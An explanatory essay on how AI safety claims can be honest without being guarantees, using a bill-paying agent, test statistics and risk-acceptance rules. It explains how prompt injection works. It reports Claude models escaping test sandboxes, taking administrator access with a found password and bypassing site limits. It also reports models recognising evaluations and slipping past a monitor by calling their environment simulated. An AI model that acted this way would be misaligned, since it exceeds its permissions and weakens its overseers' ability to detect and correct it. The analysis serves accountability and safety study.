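# Communicating that AI safety cannot be guaranteed while still making commitments

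## What developers and regulators can and cannot promise about AI safety

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the regulators that oversee them and the outside evaluators that test their systems all make public statements about AI safety. None of them can truthfully promise that an advanced AI system will cause no serious harm. Customers, courts and the public still want something they can rely on. An honest speaker can describe the remaining danger and make promises about its own conduct.

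Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and that this agent reads the user's email and pays the bills it finds there. A thief could send an email containing hidden instructions to pay the thief. Security researchers call this prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker and not the user. The company might say any of the following about its agent (all three statements are invented):

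- "It is safe."
- "No system is perfectly safe."
- "In our test 12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded. We will publish this figure every quarter and switch the feature off if it passes 20."

The company can't know that "It is safe" is true unless it knows how the agent will respond to every email it might ever receive, and it can test only a sample. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a team hired to look for weaknesses may find none even when the risk is high, because bugs often escape such searches, especially when the testers have little access or few resources. In their glossary, they define the safety of an AI system as being unlikely to cause harm. An engineer who says "It is safe" may mean only that, but the customer probably takes it to mean that the agent will never pay a thief. Even the engineer's meaning is of little use to the customer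 until someone adds how unlikely the harm is, and in what kind of use.

"No system is perfectly safe" is true of any product, and it would still be true if half of all attempts to steal money through an AI agent succeeded. A customer learns nothing from it about a particular agent, and the company has made no commitment that it could later break. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". That remark would have the same defect if OpenAI had said nothing more.

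The statement with the figures contains a report and two promises. The report gives an attack success rate of 1.2 per cent, which is the share of attempted attacks in a defined test that succeeded. A customer's chance of losing money also depends on how many thieves try, whether they are better at it than the testers were, and how much the agent may spend without asking, so the customer cannot work it out from the rate alone. But the rate is enough for a customer to decide, say, that the agent may draft payments but not send them.

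The two promises concern things the company controls. If the company publishes no figure for a quarter, or the figure reaches 21 and the feature stays on, anyone can see that it has broken its word. The limit of 20 allows for some chance variation. If the company ran 1,000 fresh attacks each quarter and the underlying rate stayed at 1.2 per cent, the count would exceed 20 by chance in about one quarter out of a hundred, so a count of 21 would be good reason to think that something had got worse. However, the statement does not specify which attacks the test must contain, so a company under pressure could keep the count low by choosing weak ones.

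### Guarantee, assurance, reassurance, residual risk, commitment

People use these words loosely, and a lock maker who sells locks for front doors can help to separate them.

A guarantee is a statement that a specified harm will never happen, such as "No burglar will ever open this lock." A single burglar who opens it makes the statement false. Shops use the word differently, to mean a promise to repair the product or refund the price. A maker can honestly make that promise even though some locks will fail.

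Assurance is justified confidence in a safety claim. It rests on evidence and is always a matter of degree. If a lock maker has locksmiths attack fifty locks for ten minutes each and they open two, a buyer has some assurance that the lock will delay an ordinary burglar. A test on five hundred locks would give more. Reassurance is a statement meant to calm people, whether or not the evidence supports it. "You can sleep soundly" is reassurance, even if the locks are excellent, because the maker would have said it just as readily if the locksmiths had opened forty.

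Residual risk is the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place. After a household fits a lock, a bolt and an alarm, a burglar may still come in through a window. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so two houses with identical locks can carry different residual risks if one of them has a safe full of jewellery. Better windows would change the household's residual risk, but assurances from the lock's maker would not.

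A commitment is a public promise that others may rely on and that counts against the speaker if broken. "If a burglar picks this lock within five years, we will replace it and pay you 500 euros" is a commitment. So is "We will have every new model attacked by outside locksmiths and publish the results." The lockmaker can keep both even if the lock fails. But a promise to pay is worth no more than the payer can afford, which is a more serious limit for AI developers than for lockmakers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warning investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer could cover, and perhaps what the whole insurance industry could.

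Anthropic has both kept and missed its commitments. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 and cited the promise. In October 2024 it had admitted to finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline that its policy then set. The delay hardly matters for safety, but it shows that a commitment with a specific deadline can be checked.

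The "others may rely on" part of the definition caused a dispute in 2026. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but dropped that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charged that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research institute GovAI was less critical, judging in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. These positions are compatible, because it can be right to withdraw a promise one is going to break even though the people who planned around it lose something. The value of a commitment therefore depends partly on how easily the speaker can withdraw it. Anthropic undertakes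 to publish policy changes on or before the day they take effect, so it can make a change without advance notice.

### Who speaks to whom, and in which documents

Much of what developers tell the world about safety appears in four kinds of document, and each has its own readers.

Bengio and colleagues describe a system card as a document in which a developer publishes the results of a model's pre-release tests, with basic details of the model's training and limits. Customers with technical staff, researchers and journalists read system cards, but most users never open one. In the card for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection test run by Gray Swan, an outside security company. This result is evidence from a test that Anthropic did not design. But the owner of an email account needs to know how often attacks get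 through, which can't be learned from a ranking alone because the best result may still be weak.

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Frameworks are typically built from if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give novices meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons, the developer will add specified security measures and monitoring. Readers, who include regulators, legislators and rival companies, have to check which sentences in a framework are commitments. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and report on its progress, but it describes the goals themselves as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Outsiders also have little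 evidence of whether developers follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments and no standardised audits, and they cite research that found earlier voluntary commitments were unevenly fulfilled.

A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the danger its models pose with safeguards in place. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. A system card describes one release, while a risk report covers all the models the company has on the market and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, the company must analyse the residual risk, meaning the risk left after its safeguards, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report is therefore the natural place to state honestly how dangerous the models are now. The company's own experts draft it, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy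 approve it. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when the report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, describing to investors what could go wrong with the business. Anthropic filed its own in October 2026. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing, including the risk that Anthropic's ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result" of the models' growing skill at hiding their objectives. Someone who has read only a favourable test result in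 an Anthropic system card will not have seen that warning. The test result and the warning concern different dangers and do not contradict each other, but they leave very different impressions.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. That description is accurate, because a securities filing exists to inform people who may lose money on shares. People concerned about other harms have to look in Anthropic's risk reports, which share buyers do not need and which the company publishes under a policy it calls voluntary.

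Regulators can promise less than many people suppose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC can require a company to disclose its risks, but it does not vouch for what the company discloses. AI regulators are in much the same position. The European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, require developers to publish or share certain information about risk, and SB 53 also covers incident reporting. An official can truthfully tell a legislature that developers must report and that the regulator will act if they do not, but not that there will be nothing to report. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was not yet enough experience with these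 rules to judge in detail whether they reduce harm.

Evaluators, the third group of speakers, include companies, research institutes and government bodies. Their readers include developers, regulators and the public. An evaluator can state what it tried, what access it had, how long it spent and what happened. It cannot control what the developer does next, so the promise to switch off the bill-paying agent at 21 successful attacks would have to come from the company that runs the agent, or from a regulator with the authority to order the shutdown.

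### Overclaiming and the disclaimer that excuses anything

Developers and regulators overclaim when they state or imply more than their evidence supports, even if they never use the word "safe". For example, a company overclaims if it says "Our testers found no successful attacks" after only twenty attempts and lets customers infer that attacks do not work. This can cause harm when a customer who believes an AI agent cannot be fooled gives it access to their savings account.

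The opposite failure is a disclaimer so broad that it excuses anything. Once a company has announced that AI carries risks, it can describe every later accident as one of those risks. Such a disclaimer also doesn't help customers decide what to entrust to the agent.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it can be hard to tell whether a company's warnings are candid or self-protective. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing an unusually candid warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it plays the danger down, mentioning the risk to human survival only briefly. Both readings have some support because the filing contains different kinds of warning. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Any AI company could write that sentence, and no event in the coming year would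 show it to be wrong. Anthropic also discloses, as Mills reports, that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to take administrator control and reach an individual's personal information. This second warning is far less grave but more useful to readers, because an investigator could check it and a customer could act on it.

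Companies that fear promising too much tend to commit to too little, and vice versa. After an embarrassing overclaim, the cautious course for a company's lawyers is to delete every definite statement and add a paragraph on the limits of technology. The company is then unlikely to say anything false, but it also says nothing that customers could hold it to. When Anthropic writes in its safety framework that it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting, the admission is accurate, and it becomes an excuse only if the company makes no definite commitments alongside it. For the bill-paying agent, the company could put "No system is perfectly safe" directly before the sentence about the 12 attacks without making that sentence less useful to the customer.

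## Why no one can guarantee that an AI system is safe

The company that sells the bill-paying agent can't guarantee that it is safe, and untested emails are only part of the reason. The full argument has five premises:

- A guarantee covers every input and every circumstance.
- Developers can test only a finite number of them.
- Attackers adapt, and they look for inputs that the developers did not test.
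- Nobody can write down in advance everything that counts as harm.
- A model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Finite testing is less of an obstacle in some other fields, where an engineer who has seen a bridge carry forty tonnes, for example, can infer that it will carry thirty. Developers of language models can't make this kind of inference, because two emails that differ by a few words can lead the same agent to different actions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different 100-word sequences, so a test of a billion emails leaves almost all of them untested. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but an attacker may still send them.

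Suppose one email in ten million contains a phrase that makes an AI agent pay the sender. A test on a million ordinary emails would probably miss the phrase. A thief who finds it can send it to every customer on the same day, so the failure rate on ordinary email poorly predicts how often the agent will fail under attack.

Defining harm is difficult even without an attacker. The company might define it as a payment to any account that is not on the customer's list of payees. An agent could avoid every such payment and still pay the plumber twice, leave the rent unpaid or reveal the customer's bank balance in a reply. The company can add each of these to the definition only after somebody has thought of it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US scientific advisory body, starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects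 and under all conditions. It concludes that a useful claim of dependability must be explicit about what it covers.

Even a well-chosen test may mislead if the model can tell it is a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, raised a similar concern after reading the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a model that acts against its developers' intentions. METR thought the model's ability to recognise an evaluation might have weakened the results.

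A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 2026 Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises to learn whether its models would attack companies outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In all the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic could not say how often the same models would do this to real companies. A developer may therefore not know whether a test has made a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

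None of this shows that any particular system is dangerous. An agent might never pay a thief in all the time it is used, but the company couldn't have known that when it sold the agent.

### One breach is enough to refute a claim of security

Computer security researchers have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers have. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that one break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because a break-in may still happen later. Observation therefore can never refute a claim that a system is insecure.

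Herley gives the example of his own account at a large online retailer, which a password of six lowercase letters had protected for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove that the password is secure, nor does it refute someone who predicts that a thief will guess it, since that person can always answer that it hasn't happened yet.

The asymmetry also affects the safeguards that experts recommend. Refuting the statement "Without this safeguard you are not secure" would require finding a secure system that lacks the safeguard, which is impossible if nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that lists of security measures only grow, because new attacks give reasons to add measures but no observation gives a reason to drop one. There is also no systematic way to rank the measures by importance, so a developer that answers every incident with another safeguard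 may end up with a long list and little idea of which items matter.

Herley's result depends on the claim having no time limit. No one can confirm the claim "No attacker will ever take money through this agent." If the company limits the claim to the period before 31 March, people can check it on 1 April, provided that the victims notice their losses. The company still can't know beforehand that the claim is true.

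*Guarantees in Security* (2024) responds to the same difficulty more constructively, by proposing that security claims should develop through counterexamples. It borrows from Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories improve when observations refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who held much the same about mathematical theorems. If an attack on the bill-paying agent succeeded, the company would learn which assumption was wrong and then publish a narrower claim or a better defence. This is a sensible way to run a research field, but it doesn't help the customer who lost money in the attack.

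### How much a clean record is worth

A clean record is still evidence, and statisticians can work out how much. Suppose that an agent fails each trial with probability p and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that survives is the solution of:

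(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They examined published series of gallbladder and appendix operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the record was compatible with a true rate of these outcomes as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They judged it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of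 choice based on one such series.

The same arithmetic applies when a company announces "Our testers found no successful attacks" after twenty attempts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and the exact calculation puts it at 14. The announcement is therefore compatible with an agent that obeys about one attacker in seven.

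### One failure in a billion hours

Industries in which a software fault could kill many people set much lower targets for failure rates, commonly less than one failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to demonstrate this through testing alone.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case that it is infeasible to establish very high reliability by testing. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one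 failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years, so the shortcut does not avoid the long wait.

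Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the dependability people demand of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. The difficulty is more often in demonstrating such dependability than in achieving it. Airliners fly on software of this kind, and its record may be excellent, but its makers couldn't have shown by testing beforehand that it would be.

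These figures do not carry over directly to AI agents. Butler and Finelli had in mind flight controls that process ten inputs a second and test rigs so expensive that engineers could rarely afford more than ten. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day but can be tested at ten inputs a second would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same target. An AI developer can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. To show that its agent makes fewer than one wrongful payment per million bills, the developer would need 3 million trials without a wrongful payment, which a large company could manage.

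The harder part is making those 3 million trials independent and similar to the emails that customers will receive next year. If the testers generated all the test emails from 500 templates, the evidence might be worth little more than 500 trials, and the bound would be 0.6 per cent rather than one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the probability of failure per input is constant, but a thief who finds a phrase that works will keep using it, which raises that probability.

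### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

In the summer of 2026 a member of the US Congress asked an AI company for something very close to a guarantee. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs in its own records and announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

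Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) specifies that the large number counts runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In the three incidents, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computers as an exercise and had switched off the safeguards that protect its released products. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. So a rate calculated from these runs does not apply to a customer who asks Claude to sort their email.

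The rule of three can be extended to runs of this kind. With no failures, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of trials. With three failures, the 3 becomes about 7.75, because if 7.75 failures were expected, three or fewer would occur only 5 per cent of the time. If the runs were independent and Anthropic missed no incidents, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 1 incident in 18,000 runs. If its search caught only half of the incidents, the bound is about 1 in 9,000.

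Neither condition held. The three incidents involved six runs, and in four of those the same model attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting runs rather than incidents gives a bound of about 1 in 12,000, but those four runs were hardly independent. The assumption that Anthropic had missed nothing was also wrong.

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply had not fully answered whether it could "now affirm that these three incidents are the only ones". By 10 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the company found them in August while gathering material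 for METR. If Anthropic had affirmed in July that there were only three incidents, the statement would have been false. A statistical bound would not have revealed the error, because the calculation assumes that the list of runs is complete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first review provided, but it still depends on how well the two stages work. Anthropic found that one of its other monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the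 environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The wide search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it cannot have had this weakness to the same degree.

The words "similar or worse severity" also do not rule out less severe events. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

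Casar also asked whether Anthropic would commit to guardrails that "guarantee no recurrence". Anthropic can truthfully say what it changed and why it expects the changes to work, but not that they will never fail. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, another 141,000 such runs would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one more incident. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet and, according to Southern, has cut live web access for internal evaluations. The old rate therefore no longer applies, and the new one will remain unknown until enough runs have accumulated.

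The incidents also show that extensive testing can miss problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a test that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that could not be solved within the permitted area. It has now added one, and it expects that other gaps remain.

### Why prompt injection may be permanent

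Testing can't establish that an agent will resist every malicious email, and some security experts doubt that developers can build one that would from today's language models. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, because language models do not separate data from instructions.

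The comparison is with an older attack on databases. A website might ask for a visitor's name and insert the answer into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. An attacker could type SQL instead of a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the answer separately, so that the database treats the answer as data whatever it contains.

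A language model has no such separation. It receives the customer's request and the text of the email as one sequence and calculates a continuation from all of it. A developer can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore any orders after that point. This makes the model less likely to obey the thief, but nothing in its design rules that out. OpenAI's remark that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" fits this account.

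The NCSC's argument explains why the weakness persists but does not prove the weakness is permanent, since somebody may yet design a model that keeps the two kinds of text apart. The argument also covers only the model, and the company can put ordinary software around it. For example, a separate payment program could refuse any transfer above 50 euros or to an account the customer has not approved. Those limits would hold even if a thief took complete control of the model.

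### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend that idea from a payment limit to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should prove mathematically that a system is safe. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, has supported similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

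Proofs are attractive because they can cover an unlimited number of cases. For example, we can know that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding every pair. A proof that the payment program never transfers more than 50 euros would cover every email that anyone could write, including those no tester thought of. If such proofs were available for whole AI systems, the limits of testing and the ingenuity of attackers would matter much less.

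The usual objection to relying on a proof of safety is that it holds only relative to its specification and its model of the world. Cryptographers learned this with DFC, a cipher submitted in the 1990s as a candidate for a new US encryption standard. Its designers offered what they called "provable" security. According to the competition's *Status Report on the First Round* (1999), the proof covered some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model, and other researchers then applied attacks from outside that model to weakened versions of the cipher. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability" but maintained that it added something of value.

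An example from ordinary software shows both how well a mathematical proof can work and where it can fail. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and its makers proved mathematically that it translates correctly. *The HACMS program*, an account of a research programme on software with such proofs, describes how John Regehr, a researcher on programming languages, tested compilers with random programs. By 2011 he had reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. In the part that the proof did cover, six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations, while every other compiler had bugs there.

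A safety proof for an AI agent needs many more assumptions than a proof about a compiler. A world model for the bill-paying agent would have to describe banks, suppliers, thieves and what people mean by their emails. If the world model left out the possibility that a thief can hack a plumber's email account and send real-looking invoices from it, the customer could lose money even though the proof was sound. In Anthropic's case, a proof that Claude could not reach outside companies would have been worthless if it assumed a sealed network, because the network was not sealed.

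Defenders of the approach can answer that every safety claim rests on assumptions, and that a proof at least forces people to write them down. A regulator can inspect twenty written assumptions more easily than the behaviour of a neural network. This is a good reason to want proofs, but Herley points out that inspectors may be unable to tell a mistaken assumption about what attackers cannot do from a correct one until a successful attack exposes the mistake.

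A serious objection to formal proofs used to be that specialists could spend years verifying a modest program. That objection is much weaker in 2026, now that AI systems write computer-checked proofs quickly and cheaply. But these proofs don't help anyone find out whether the world model matches the world. People have to check that by observation and testing, and finite testing always has limits.

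The company can therefore honestly make only a narrow, conditional guarantee. It could say that the agent will never transfer more than 50 euros at a time, provided that the payment program runs as written and nobody bypasses it. A customer may find that more useful than a broad claim about safety, because it limits the size of each loss.

### Unavoidable, or only expensive to avoid

A company can abuse the argument that no one can guarantee safety, just as it can abuse a broad disclaimer, by calling a risk unavoidable when it could have removed the risk by spending more money or accepting a less attractive product.

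No developer can prove that a model will never misbehave, but Anthropic did not need such a proof to keep its test exercises off the internet. It lists ordinary precautions that could have prevented its three incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs as the tests ran and telling Claude which systems were off limits. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

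The model's behaviour was also partly the result of a choice. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting round the obstacle. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company released it. At the time, there was little evidence for the exercises, and the difference between the two versions on safety tests was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

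Prompt injection deserves the same scrutiny. The NCSC may well be right that no developer can make a language model immune to it, but the company that sells the bill-paying agent could end this kind of theft now by letting the agent draft payments and not send them. The theft is unavoidable only in a product that reads strangers' emails and pays bills without the customer's approval. A company that prefers to sell that product could say so: "We could remove this risk by making you send each payment yourself. We have not done so because most of our customers would stop using the feature."

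## Residual risk and who decides that it is acceptable

A company that lets its AI agent send payments without requiring the customer's approval for each one has accepted a residual risk on its customers' behalf. Every manufacturer makes such decisions, and older industries have developed rules for them, including how much risk may remain and who may accept it.

### Safety as freedom from intolerable risk

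ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A product can therefore be safe and still injure someone. Kitchen knives cut thousands of people every year, but few of us would call an ordinary one unsafe.

Under this definition, people ask how much risk remains and whether it is tolerable, rather than whether the maker can guarantee that no harm will occur. The guide advises writers to avoid "safe" as a label, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take the word as a promise that there is no risk. Some AI researchers have adopted the same approach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

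Engineers can estimate how often an agent will pay a thief, but they can't determine by measurement how many thefts are acceptable in exchange for convenience. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the people affected, including regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. In practice, the developer often makes this decision alone.

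The timing of the decision matters too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. A company that tests first can set its limit just above whatever result it got. If the seller of the bill-paying agent had chosen its limit of 20 successful attacks only after counting 19, customers would learn very little from the limit.

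Accepting a risk doesn't reduce it, and neither does transferring it to someone else, so Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from their category of risk mitigation. For example, an insurer may repay a customer whose money was stolen, but the theft has still happened.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law rests on the principle that people who create a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, explained in 2001 how it applies the principle and published numerical limits. They refer to one person's chance of being killed by the activity in a year:

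- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the HSE regards the risk as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for more safeguards.
- Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if the owner of the activity has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

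Suppose a factory has 500 workers, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in an accident in any year. That risk is within the middle band. On average, one worker would die every ten years. A new ventilation system would halve the risk, preventing about one death over twenty years. If analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a system that costs £3 million.

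ALARP would probably require the safeguard. The owner may refuse it only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. The owner could probably refuse a system costing £40 million. The law sets no exact ratio, so the cases in between are open to argument, but the owner has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. An English court established this test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall.

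The same reasoning can help to distinguish a risk that a company cannot avoid from one that is merely burdensome to avoid. Suppose the bill-paying agent has 100,000 customers, thieves succeed 200 times a year, and a payment program limits each theft to 50 euros. The customers together lose at most 10,000 euros a year. Making them approve every payment would prevent the thefts but take each customer an hour a year, or 100,000 hours in total. The company could fairly call that burden grossly disproportionate to the losses it would prevent.

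Without the limit, the average theft might be 5,000 euros and the total loss 1 million. If an hour of a customer's time is worth 15 euros, approving the payments costs 1.5 million. That is more than the thefts cost but not grossly more, so the company should either require approval or find a cheaper safeguard, such as the 50-euro limit.

ALARP is harder to apply to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of the harm would seem infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible may stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. To use ALARP for such risks, a regulator has to assign a finite value to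 the loss or set an upper limit on the probability.

### Regulators that publish a number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publicly stated in 1986 how much risk it would accept from nuclear power plants. Under its safety goals, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should likewise not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

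About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal comes to about 1 prompt death a year for every 2 million people living close to a plant, and the cancer goal to about 1 in 500,000. The NRC told people near reactors how small it wanted the added danger to be, without promising that there would be no accident, and people could say whether they agreed. The goals guide the NRC's regulations as a whole, and individual plants do not have to prove that they meet them.

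The HSE also proposed to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years at a single major industrial site. AI developers have published similar thresholds for severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't state how likely such an incident would have to be for OpenAI to find the risk unacceptable.

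### Acceptance rules for AI

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It doesn't set a numerical limit, and the provider is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Providers must also reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those they cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system. As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

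Article 9 does not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers of the most capable of these models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. In a step called systemic risk acceptance determination, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has defined itself.

OpenAI's framework shows how one developer carries out this step. The company sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. In biology, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests the model, judges which tier it has reached, considers the safeguards and adds a safety margin. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It then writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and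 what foreseeable conditions might make that justification fail.

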